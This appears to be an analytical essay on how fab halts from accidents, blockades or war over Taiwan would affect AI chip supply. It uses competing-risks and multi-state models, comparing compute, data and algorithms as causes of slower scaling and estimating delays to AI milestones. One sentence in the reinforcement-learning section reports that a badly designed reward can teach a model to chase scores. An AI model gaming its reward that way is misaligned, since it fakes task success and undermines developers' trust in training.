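Chips already in packaging and assembly delay the shortfall by two to four months on typical production times, but the delay could be longer. Epoch AI's *Methodology* allows 8 to 14 weeks between the fab and the sale of the finished chip, and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported installation times in 2025 that ranged from a few weeks to three months. Adding these times together, AI developers would notice a fab halt after about two and a half to six months.

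They could use that time to extend rental contracts or put off retiring old machines, but it would not bring them any more chips. Unsold stock could provide some. Nvidia had roughly 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably meant for Chinese customers. If they were all still unsold, they would replace about a week of the industry's current sales.

### Who goes without

AI companies can outbid other chip buyers, just as chipmakers can outbid other helium users, but only for parts that those buyers also use. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor wafers, but more than 90% of its advanced packaging and HBM.

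Suppose a halt removed half of the world's advanced wafers. AI designers could still get their 12% of normal output if everyone else, mainly makers of phones and computers, cut their use from 88% to 38%. AI designers could afford to outbid these buyers. A 5-nanometre wafer costs about $17,500 and yields dozens of AI processors, and an H100 sells for about $25,000. Doubling the wafer price would therefore add less than $1,000 to the cost of each chip.

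AI designers could not make up for a packaging halt by outbidding other buyers, because they already use 90% of normal output. If a halt removed 30% of packaging capacity and they took everything that was left, their supply would fall to 70% of normal output, a loss of 22%. Outbidding others would not make up for an HBM halt either, although memory makers could slowly convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM.

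Outbidding other buyers is slow even for processor wafers. A half-finished wafer of phone chips cannot become a wafer of AI chips, so the fab can switch only wafers it has not yet started, and those take a full cycle time to finish. Contracts with phone makers would slow the switch further. The 12% share is probably higher by now, which would leave fewer wafers to take from others.

AI companies clearly want more chips. Mark Zuckerberg said, as quoted by Stratechery, that Meta keeps building what it thinks is an aggressive amount of infrastructure and then finds it could profitably use more. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that demand for language models' output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

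The leading developers can also take compute from other AI users, and installed chips can switch users within weeks. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of one data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another. The five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran advertising and recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and cloud customers' work.

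This gives the leaders a buffer. If two of them held 20% of the installed base, and a halt left the base 26% short, they could stay on their own trend by raising their share to 27%. But the buffer is shrinking. Epoch AI calculates that if two such companies grew a third faster than the industry, they would use about 80% of the world's compute within five years. After the same halt, they would then need 108% of the remaining compute to stay on trend, so they would have to absorb much of the loss themselves.

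### What past halts would have cost

The January 2025 earthquake came closer than any other recorded halt to affecting the installed base. Press reports estimated that it ruined 25,000 to 30,000 wafers in Fab 18. By Epoch AI's count, TSMC made 686,000 wafers on its 3- and 5-nanometre processes that quarter, so the loss was about 4%, or three to four days of output. If AI chips had borne a proportional share of the loss, the installed base would have been about 1% smaller that spring.

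The actual effect on AI was probably close to zero, because packaging and HBM, not processor wafers, were limiting the output of AI chips that year. A 1% shortfall would have been undetectable anyway. Epoch AI's estimates for most individual chips could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and its estimates of total quarterly sales rose by 43%, 12% and 28% in the first three quarters of 2025. Losing a whole month would be noticeable, since a quarter's sales would fall by about 16% instead of rising by 26%.

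The other halts either affected plants that made no AI chips or were too small to matter. The table compares them with two hypothetical cases, assuming a nine-month doubling time and capacity that keeps growing.

| Event | AI chip output lost, in days | Short at resumption | Short a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renesas fire, 2021 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| TSMC earthquake, January 2025 | 4 at most | 1% | Under 0.5% |
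| The Renesas fire, if it had hit a site making two thirds of AI processors | 37 | 9% | 4% |
| The 60-day blockade of Taiwan from the earlier example | 111 | 24% | 10% |

The third row is two thirds of the 55 days of output that the Naka building lost. It leaves out scrapped wafers and any wait for EUV machines, so a fire on that scale in Tainan would probably cause a larger loss.

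## Compute, data and algorithms as competing risks

Developers might run out of useful training data, or of ideas for better algorithms, years before a war or an earthquake stops chip production. If so, the halt in production would not be what slowed AI. A forecast of whether chip supply will end AI scaling therefore has to include the chance that data or algorithms will end it first.

Medical statisticians face the same problem when a heart patient dies of cancer, because nobody can observe when the heart would have failed. They call the two diseases competing risks, meaning possible causes of the same event, where whichever occurs first prevents the others from causing it.

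### Hazards and shares

Each cause k has its own hazard rate, called the cause-specific hazard:

λₖ(t) = P(k ends scaling between t and t + Δt, given that it was still going at t) / Δt

Here Δt is a very short interval. The total hazard λ is the sum of the hazards of all the causes. If these hazards are constant, the chance that scaling is still going after t years is e^(−λt).

The cumulative incidence of a cause is the probability that it has struck first by a given date. To find it, one takes the chance that scaling has lasted until each moment, multiplies it by the hazard of cause k, and adds up the results. With constant hazards the sum is:

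Fₖ(t) = (λₖ / λ) × (1 − e^(−λt))

The bracket is the chance that some cause has struck, and λₖ / λ is the share of it that belongs to cause k.

The hazards in this table are invented. They add up to 12% a year, and the period is ten years.

| Cause | Hazard per year | Strikes first within ten years | Strikes within ten years if it were the only cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 4% | 23% | 33% |
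| Data | 5% | 29% | 39% |
| Algorithms | 3% | 17% | 26% |
| None | – | 30% | – |

Applying the Poisson formula to compute alone gives 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. This is the chance that compute would end scaling if data and algorithms never could. It can't be the chance that compute ends scaling when all three risks are present, because the percentages in the last column and the 30% chance that nothing strikes add up to 128% instead of 100%.

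The 23% also depends on hazards unrelated to chips. If the data hazard fell from 5% to 1%, the compute figure would rise to 28%, even if the risk to fabs had not increased.

### When scaling has stalled

Estimating a hazard requires a clearly defined event, and none of the inputs is likely to stop growing completely. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google DeepMind researchers, is a useful starting point. It estimates that each year hardware improvements give 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. Multiplying the three gives growth of about 11-fold a year in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for how well developers use it.

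Scaling counts as stalled here if effective compute grows at less than half that rate for several years. Because growth compounds, half the rate is the square root of the yearly factor, about 3.4-fold a year. A threshold of a third or two thirds might also be reasonable.

### Limits on compute when every fab is running

By the earlier estimates, interruptions have a combined hazard of 4% a year, half of it from war. Compute could also grow more slowly without an interruption, if money or electricity is short or construction is slow.

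Funding for larger training clusters could run short around the end of the decade. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post on an AI forum, estimates that a leading training cluster cost $4 to $5 billion in 2024 and that one under construction for 2026 would cost $22 to $28 billion. At that pace, a cluster would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The post describes the 2028 figure as barely plausible and the 2030 figure as out of reach unless AI has become far more useful by then.

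If spending stopped rising, compute would grow only as fast as chips became cheaper. According to the post, that would be 1.4-fold a year, compared with 3.55-fold a year for leading clusters from 2022 to 2026. Compute is expected to grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and another 2,000-fold increase would then take 22 years. A commenter thinks 1.56-fold a year is more realistic because chipmakers would keep adding capacity. If chip designers gave up their high profit margins, the post estimates that the 22 years would shorten by less than three.

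Construction times slow growth more gradually. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about six months, building a large data centre takes one to three years, and building a new leading-edge fab takes four to five. When Epoch AI made the estimate, OpenAI's stock of compute was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have reached a trillion dollars around 2030. With longer lead times it would get there around 2035, an average growth rate of 1.5-fold a year. Epoch AI allows that the extra delay might be only four months per tenfold increase, which would make the slowdown smaller.

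Electricity supply contributes to the same delay. The largest American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. In early 2026, though, chip supply limited TSMC's customers more than electricity did.

A slowdown in spending would probably cause a stall only if algorithmic progress slowed too. A hazard of 5% a year is a reasonable judgement for the next decade, which means a 39% chance of a stall within ten years if nothing else could cause one. Most of that risk falls after 2028.

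### Whether text runs out

Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token, so:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. If the best results come from using r tokens per parameter, the text a developer needs is:

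D = √(r × C / 6)

At a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, a hundredfold increase in compute calls for only ten times as much text. But *Slowdown After 2028* traces a rise in the best ratio, from 20 tokens per parameter in a well-known 2022 experiment to 40 for a large Meta model. Newer mixture-of-experts models save compute by using only a small part of their parameters for each token, but they may need 240 training tokens for each parameter in use.

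The table uses that ratio of 240 and a data set of 40 trillion tokens, the size Meta disclosed for a 2025 model.

| Compute for one pretraining run | Tokens needed | Passes through 40 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 63 trillion | 1.6 |
| 10²⁷ | 200 trillion | 5 |
| 4 × 10²⁷ | 400 trillion | 10 |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 1,400 trillion | 35 |

In a 2023 experiment that the post cites, repeating a data set about five times worked nearly as well as having five times as much new text, and up to 15 passes still helped somewhat. The post forecast that leading models of 2026 would use 4 × 10²⁷ operations, which would require more text than Common Crawl contains. Common Crawl is a public archive of the web that held about 240 trillion tokens before 2023, much of it poor-quality text. By the same estimate, even heavy repetition would not be enough by 2028 or 2029.

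The forecast now looks too early, because training runs have been much smaller than the post assumed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), this total includes later stages of training as well as pretraining. In a reply there, the forecaster Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need fewer than two passes over 40 trillion tokens.

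There may be less room than that suggests. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) says that developers train leading models on up to 100 times the usual number of tokens per parameter, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Raising the ratio to 2,000 in the formula gives 183 trillion tokens for a run of 10²⁶ operations, or nearly five passes. A run ten times larger would need about 14 passes, close to the point where repetition stops helping. The repetition experiment also used data sets of less than a trillion tokens. Larger ones may already repeat the same facts many times in different words, in which case each extra pass would add less.

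### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

Since 2024, developers have also made large gains with reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. This stage requires good tasks rather than more text.

Developers measure pretraining by its loss, which *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains with a short example. Given "I really like", a model assigns a probability to each possible next token, including "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a long text. A lower loss means better prediction. The table gives figures for four OpenAI models, taken from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). The capability score is Anthropic's version of the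 Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in pretraining, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3 despite clearly better pretraining. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

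A serious argument in 2025 was that such gains would soon end. *Slowdown After 2028* cites an experiment in which models trained with reinforcement learning beat their pretrained versions when each had a few attempts at a problem, but the pretrained versions began to do better somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. That suggested that the training made models more reliable at tasks they could already solve, so pretraining would still limit what they could do.

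Later results make that limit look less binding. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up at about the time developers began using more reinforcement learning and letting models reason for longer. One of its four measures, a test that allows only five attempts at writing code and no outside tools, shows no speed-up. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions, so the gains may be narrower than the headline indices imply.

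Synthetic data, which models generate, could also extend the supply. Genewein and colleagues expect that developers may get past a shortage of good text fairly smoothly by training on data that models generate while acting in simulations and in the real world. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, but they have no particular reason to think its gains are limited. Reinforcement learning tasks have their own quality problem, though. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic, which runs thousands of training environments, believes a single badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores.

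Data therefore looks like a smaller risk than it did in 2025, and 2% a year is a fair estimate. The risk would be higher if developers returned to much larger pretraining runs.

### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic progress has continued for more than a decade, but its speed is hard to measure. Genewein and colleagues use an estimate of threefold a year, based largely on image recognition since 2012, and cite a 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues of about sixfold a year for recent models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

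Patel and Han tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better model designs. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public data set, trained small models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Data accounted for about two thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

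Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-millionth of 10²⁶, and small models gain more from carefully chosen text. Patel and Han also think better designs were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible, which a test at a fixed small size can't capture. Even so, the result makes the data and algorithm risks harder to separate, because if developers ran out of ways to select better text, most measures would show slower algorithmic progress.

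*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Radar Digital gives METR's range for the speedup as four to ten times.

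A loss of 0.904 means that GPT-4o gave the correct next token a probability of about 40% on average (the geometric mean). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, has a loss of 0.761, or 47%. An internal OpenAI model has reached 0.732, or 48%.

A burst of progress can come from a backlog of ideas, so it doesn't show that ideas are unlimited. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and more compute at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise sees little change in OpenAI's pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If they are right, some of the speed-up in 2026 is catching up, and progress should slow once the backlog is gone. Mowshowitz also mentions a suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement,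 but doubts it.

The speed-up is smaller in Anthropic's figures. The loss of its models, measured on a different data set, fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, about 0.020 a year. An internal model reached 0.225 in November, a fall of 0.043 a year since April, or about twice the earlier pace. This slightly overstates the speed-up, because the earlier dates are for public models and the latest is for an unreleased one.

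Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to 机器之心, he says that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent gains in ability, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations for one model. *Slowdown After 2028* puts GPT-4, trained in 2022, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Most of the 2026 Claude models thus used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4, while the largest training clusters grew about 160-fold.

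Anthropic has some stake in this account, since its executive Sam McCandlish believes the company trains models more efficiently than its rivals. But according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish also says that publishing the numbers puts the company at a competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic is asking regulators to lower their compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations, which would bring more of its own models under the rules. The account is credible for Anthropic but may not hold for every developer.

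Algorithms have improved every year since 2012. Under a Jeffreys prior, 14 years without a stop gives a hazard of 0.5/14, or 3.6% a year. Progress has recently sped up and AI is doing a growing share of research work, so a lower estimate of 2% a year seems reasonable, though it would look too low if the backlog ran out in 2027.

### The model with real estimates

| Cause | Hazard per year | Strikes first within ten years |
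|---|---|---|
| Interruption of chip output | 4% | 22% |
| Slower growth of compute | 5% | 28% |
| Data | 2% | 11% |
| Algorithms | 2% | 11% |
| None | – | 27% |

One of the two compute risks occurs first in half of all cases. The hazard rates for the risks other than interruption are judgements, and doubling or halving any of them would be defensible.

The 22% figure is misleading because the model counts every interruption as the end of scaling. Chips already installed can, within a year, close most of the gap left by a short halt, and chip output would eventually recover even from a war. Slowdowns with other causes can end too, as the one in OpenAI's pretraining did in 2026.

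### When one cause is not enough

The competing-risks model also assumes that any one cause can end scaling alone. The growth rates from Genewein and colleagues allow a rough test of this assumption. The table gives the yearly growth of effective compute when different inputs slow down, using both estimates of algorithmic progress.

| What changes | Algorithms threefold a year | Algorithms sixfold a year |
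|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.3 | 22.5 |
| Spending grows 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold | 6.8 | 13.5 |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Compute stops growing | 3.0 (stall) | 6.0 |
| Algorithmic progress stops | 3.8 | 3.8 (stall) |
| Spending stops growing and algorithms improve at half speed | 2.6 (stall) | 3.7 (stall) |
| Growth below which scaling has stalled | 3.4 | 4.7 |

No single change causes a stall under both estimates. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, scaling continues even when compute stops growing entirely. The last combination, flat spending with algorithms improving at half speed, causes a stall under both estimates, although each change is milder than a complete stop.

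Multiplying the inputs may overstate how easily one can replace another. Cunningham and colleagues list compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers, data and human labour as possible bottlenecks, meaning inputs that others cannot easily replace. They also cite the opposite view for data, that most algorithmic progress has let developers get more from the same text.

### Dependence between the causes

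The cumulative incidence formula is valid whether or not the causes are independent. Independence matters when someone uses the model to predict what would happen if one risk disappeared. The 33% figure for compute alone requires independence, and so does the claim that a lower data hazard would leave the compute hazard unchanged. Records of which cause occurred first cannot show whether the causes are independent, because nobody observes when the other causes would have occurred.

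Compute and algorithms depend on each other through experiments, and some ideas produce large gains only at scale. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might save a tenth more compute than older designs in a run of 10²⁰ operations but be four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A developer without the chips for the larger run might discard the idea.

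AI systems might eventually do enough research to keep algorithms improving on a fixed supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would happen if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since the launch of coding agents is 9%, and rising. Below 15%, algorithmic progress slows without more chips or researchers.

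A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guesses that if developers stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve, because they would learn to use what they had more efficiently. An accident that halted chip output for three months would be over long before then, but a war could cut output for five years. Long interruptions are therefore much more likely than short ones to slow algorithmic progress.

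Funding also links the causes. After a war over Taiwan, spending on data centres could stay low even once the fabs reopened. Better algorithms make AI products more useful, which brings in revenue to buy chips.

### A model in which AI progress can recover

A multi-state model handles recovery by letting the world move between conditions instead of ending in one. Three states are enough here:

- normal: chips arrive on trend and effective compute grows at its usual rate
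- interrupted: an accident, blockade or war has cut chip output below normal
- stalled: fabs are running, but effective compute grows at less than half its usual rate

Each possible move has its own hazard.

| From | To | Rate per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Interrupted | 4% | The hazard of interruption |
| Normal | Stalled | 9% | Slower compute growth, data and algorithms combined |
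| Interrupted | Normal | 24% | Two thirds of interruptions |
| Interrupted | Stalled | 12% | The other third |
| Stalled | Normal | 20% | An average stall of five years |

The rates for leaving the interrupted state come from its average length. If accidents and blockades cut output for half a year, wars cut it for five years, and the two groups are equally common, the average is 2.75 years. The world leaves the state at a rate of 1/2.75, or about 36% a year. The one-third share of interruptions that lead to a stall assumes that two wars in three do and that accidents and short blockades never do. That share and the five-year stall are both invented.

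Let N, I and S be the probabilities of being in the normal, interrupted and stalled states. They change each year by:

- dI/dt = 0.04 N − 0.36 I
- dS/dt = 0.09 N + 0.12 I − 0.20 S
- N = 1 − I − S

The table gives the probabilities after ten years, starting from N = 1. In the first column, "interrupted" means that an interruption ended scaling for good, and "stalled" means that another cause did. In the middle column, interruptions can end but stalls are permanent.

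| State after ten years | Competing risks | Interruptions end | Interruptions and stalls end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 27% | 35% | 63% |
| Interrupted | 22% | 5% | 7% |
| Stalled | 50% | 60% | 30% |

Allowing recovery from interruptions raises the chance of a normal world by only eight percentage points. It also raises the chance of a stall, because a world that has recovered from a fire or a blockade can still stall for lack of money or ideas. Most of the improvement in the last column comes from letting stalls end, so the result depends heavily on how long they last. If they lasted ten years on average instead of five, the chance of being stalled after a decade would be 41%, and the chance of a normal world 53%. The two "AI winters", periods of low funding and slow progress in the 1970s and from the late 1980s, make an average of five to ten years plausible.

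Time spent in each state is a better measure of the damage than the state in the final year. In the model where both interruptions and stalls can end, the world spends an average of 0.6 of the ten years interrupted and 2.1 stalled. About one stall in ten begins with an interruption. Interruptions therefore directly account for roughly a fifth of the time lost, and somewhat more when the stalls they set off are included.

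The model also accounts for repair speed. Halving the average length of an interruption would cut the expected interrupted time from 0.6 years to about 0.4. It would change nothing in the competing-risks model, which assumes that scaling ends when the first fab stops.

A model with a single state for all interruptions doesn't distinguish short ones from long ones. In a model with two such states, one for accidents and blockades that lasts on average half a year and one for wars that lasts on average five years, war accounts for more than four fifths of the interrupted time.

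## What an interruption does to AI timelines

AI forecasts usually give a date for a milestone, such as the first system that can do nearly all office work, so the average time lost over a decade is awkward to use in them. An interruption delays the milestone only if it begins early enough. The chance of that depends mostly on how soon the milestone is due, and the length of the delay depends on how heavily AI progress relies on new chips.

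### Whether an interruption comes first

Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard of an interruption is 3% a year. The Poisson formula then gives a 9% chance that one begins within three years and a 36% chance within fifteen. Two forecasters who agree on the annual risk can therefore differ fourfold on the chance of an interruption before powerful AI, if one expects powerful AI in three years and the other in fifteen.

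Some current forecasts leave very little time for an interruption before Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate nearly all white-collar work. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has a median date of July 2027 for TED-AI, while its own model gives February 2029. At the estimated 4% a year for accidents, blockades and war combined, the chance of an interruption is 2% before the earlier date and 8% before the later one. By January 2043 it would be 47%.

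Even the 2% is too high, because AI developers would notice a fab halt only after two and a half to six months. Most of the chips that will matter in July 2027 have therefore already left the fab. An interruption would have to begin by about March to make any difference by then, and the chance of that is roughly 1%. A war could still delay AI in other ways, for example by frightening investors.

Forecasters who are unsure when a milestone will arrive should work out the chance of an interruption before each possible date and average those chances, not the dates. If the milestone is equally likely to arrive in 2 years or in 20, a 3% annual hazard gives a 6% chance that an interruption comes first in the 2-year case and a 45% chance in the 20-year case, for an average of 25%. Almost nine tenths of that average comes from the 20-year case, so fab fires and blockades matter mainly if AI takes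 a long time anyway.

Both TED-AI forecasts use a fixed projection of compute growth, about 180% a year in ronbodkin's model. Neither date therefore allows for an interruption.

### Ten steps multiplied together

One forecast that does include war is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an essay contest held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The contest asked for the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043, defined as AI that could do nearly all valuable tasks at about human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten things that must happen, estimated the chance of each given that those before it had happened, and multiplied the estimates to get 0.4%. The judges' own estimates ranged from about 10% to 45%.

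| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Someone invents algorithms for AGI | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots become widespread | 60% |
| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail AGI | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail AGI | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail AGI | 90% |
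| Depressions do not derail AGI | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Their main worry about war is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. They think sanctions alone would shut down most AI chip production, even if the invasion did not start a wider war. They also expect the risk to rise as AGI approaches, because a country that expects to lose its markets and military power may lash out. A 30% chance over about 20 years is 1.8% a year, close to the working estimate of 2% for a war that reaches Taiwan's fabs.

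The two figures measure different things, though, because a war counts as derailment only if it delays AGI past 2043. In a later exchange with a critic, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said that losing TSMC would delay AGI by a handful of years, which might have even odds of pushing it past 2043 if it was due in the five or ten years before then. If half of wars did that, a 30% chance of derailment would require a 60% chance of war, or 4.6% a year. That is at the high end of forecasts for Taiwan.

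War also contributes little to the low estimate. Removing the war step raises the overall probability only from 0.4% to 0.6%. The first five steps, which cover technology and production, alone bring the probability down to 1.1%.

One objection to the method is that multiplying ten probabilities nearly always gives a small number. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise this objection and name two errors that would make the method unfair, one of which is overlooking other routes to the same result. They reply that their steps are generic and assume little about how AGI will work, except that it will run on chips made in expensive fabs.

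The other mistake is to use each step's chance on its own instead of its chance once the earlier steps have happened. Suppose ten steps each have a 50% chance on their own, but each of the other nine has a 90% chance once the first has happened. The chance that all ten happen is 19%, but multiplying the ten 50% figures gives 0.1%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for this. They assume that a world on its way to AGI would build fabs faster, have cheaper chips, and face higher risks of war and regulation.

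That is a good answer, but it leaves out timing. The risk of war matters only until AGI arrives. If the technical steps were complete by 2030, the world would have to avoid a war for about four more years, and with a 1.8% risk each year, the chance of that is 93%. The 70% estimate fits only if AGI would otherwise arrive near 2043, so anyone who raises the first five probabilities because AI is moving quickly should also raise the probability of avoiding war.

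Progress since 2023 has weakened Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's argument most on its first three steps. They doubted that AI could learn quickly, because people acquire many skills through years of feedback on one attempt after another. Developers now train models in thousands of simulated environments, although this works best when a computer can grade the result.

The 16% for running costs is the lowest figure in the list, and it rests on a comparison with the human brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, compared with about 2 × 10¹⁵ for an H100. One human equivalent would need 50,000 to 500,000 H100s, so the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could have run only 40 to 400 of them. Companies already run far more coding agents than that at once, so the brain estimate looks much too high for the abilities AI has today. But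 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for an error of four orders of magnitude in either direction, and the remaining human abilities could need more compute.

Regulation looks more likely than it did in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues for laws that would slow AI development, though he still opposes a pause. Such a law would probably delay AGI by months, which would have little effect on whether it arrives by 2043.

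If the first three probabilities are changed to 95%, 90% and 70%, which are invented figures, and the rest stay the same, the total rises from 0.4% to 6%. Dropping the robot step, which has no bearing on milestones such as automated AI research, raises it to 10%. The five derailment steps multiply to 38%, so they now lower the total about as much as the chip production and running cost steps combined. The derailment steps matter less as the expected date gets closer.

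### How slower compute growth delays longer tasks

Forecasting the delay requires a rule that links compute to ability. METR measures an AI agent's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do software tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives the rule that time horizon grows in proportion to compute.

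Let Y be the time horizon, C the compute used for training, E the compute used for experiments, and A the factor by which better algorithms multiply training compute. Whitfill and colleagues start with two equations:

- Y = F(A × C)
- dA/dt = k × A^(1−b) × E^a

In the first, F is some function that turns effective compute into ability. The second is a standard economic model of research, in which k, a and b are positive constants. More experiments produce more improvements, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

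Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithms:

g_A = k × E^a / A^b

This rate stays steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so a × g_E = b × g_A. Algorithms then improve at a/b times the growth rate of experiment compute. When compute is growing quickly, the system gets close to this balance within months.

The first equation gives the growth of the time horizon as γ × (g_C + g_A), where γ is the percentage rise in time horizon from a 1% rise in effective compute. If training and experiment compute both grow at a rate g, then:

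g_Y = γ × (1 + a/b) × g

The time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, and an earlier study put a/b at 0.95 for OpenAI. Together, these estimates imply that a tenfold increase in compute lengthens the time horizon nearly eightfold.

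The test of whether γ is constant used two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but were trained with the same algorithms, so any difference in ability should come from compute. Across 30 data points, a single value of γ explained 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and test. This rose to 95% after correcting for the larger Llama models being trained on the same amount of text as the smaller ones.

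The check has weaknesses. Most of the time horizons were inferred from ordinary benchmarks, and the largest models fell a little below the line, which suggests diminishing returns. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive because it covers only two model families. More importantly, the algorithms were the same within each family, so the test shows only the effect of changing compute alone. It cannot show whether algorithms would stop improving if compute stopped growing.

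Whitfill and colleagues then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which compute keeps growing at about its old rate until roughly 2028 and then slows. On that forecast, AI that can do one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 slips by one year and one due in 2031 by three. The delays are much longer after allowing for diminishing returns, growing from two years to seven for one-week tasks at 50% reliability.

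### The delay from a halt

OpenAI's forecast describes a lasting slowdown and a fab accident causes a temporary one, but the same rule can give the delay in both cases. If the time horizon depends on compute alone in the long run, each milestone needs a certain amount of compute, and the delay is the extra time it takes to reach that amount.

The table applies this to a halt that starts today, assuming the installed base normally doubles every nine months. In the three-month case, chipmakers keep adding capacity during the halt. In the war case, chip deliveries fall to 15% of their old rate and then grow by 50% a year, as in the earlier example. Both cases are hypothetical, and both leave out chip failures and the months before a halt affects data centres.

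| Installed base the milestone needs | Due without a halt | Delay from a three-month halt | Delay from a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 9 months | 48 days | 2.6 years |
| Four times today's | 18 months | 25 days | 4.1 years |
| Ten times today's | 30 months | 10 days | 5.7 years |

A short halt in compute supply barely delays distant milestones, because the shortfall shrinks over time. After a war, growth stays slow for years, so distant milestones are delayed the most.

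A leading developer would lose less than the table implies if it could take compute from other users. Tripling its share of the installed base would add as much compute as about 14 months of normal growth.

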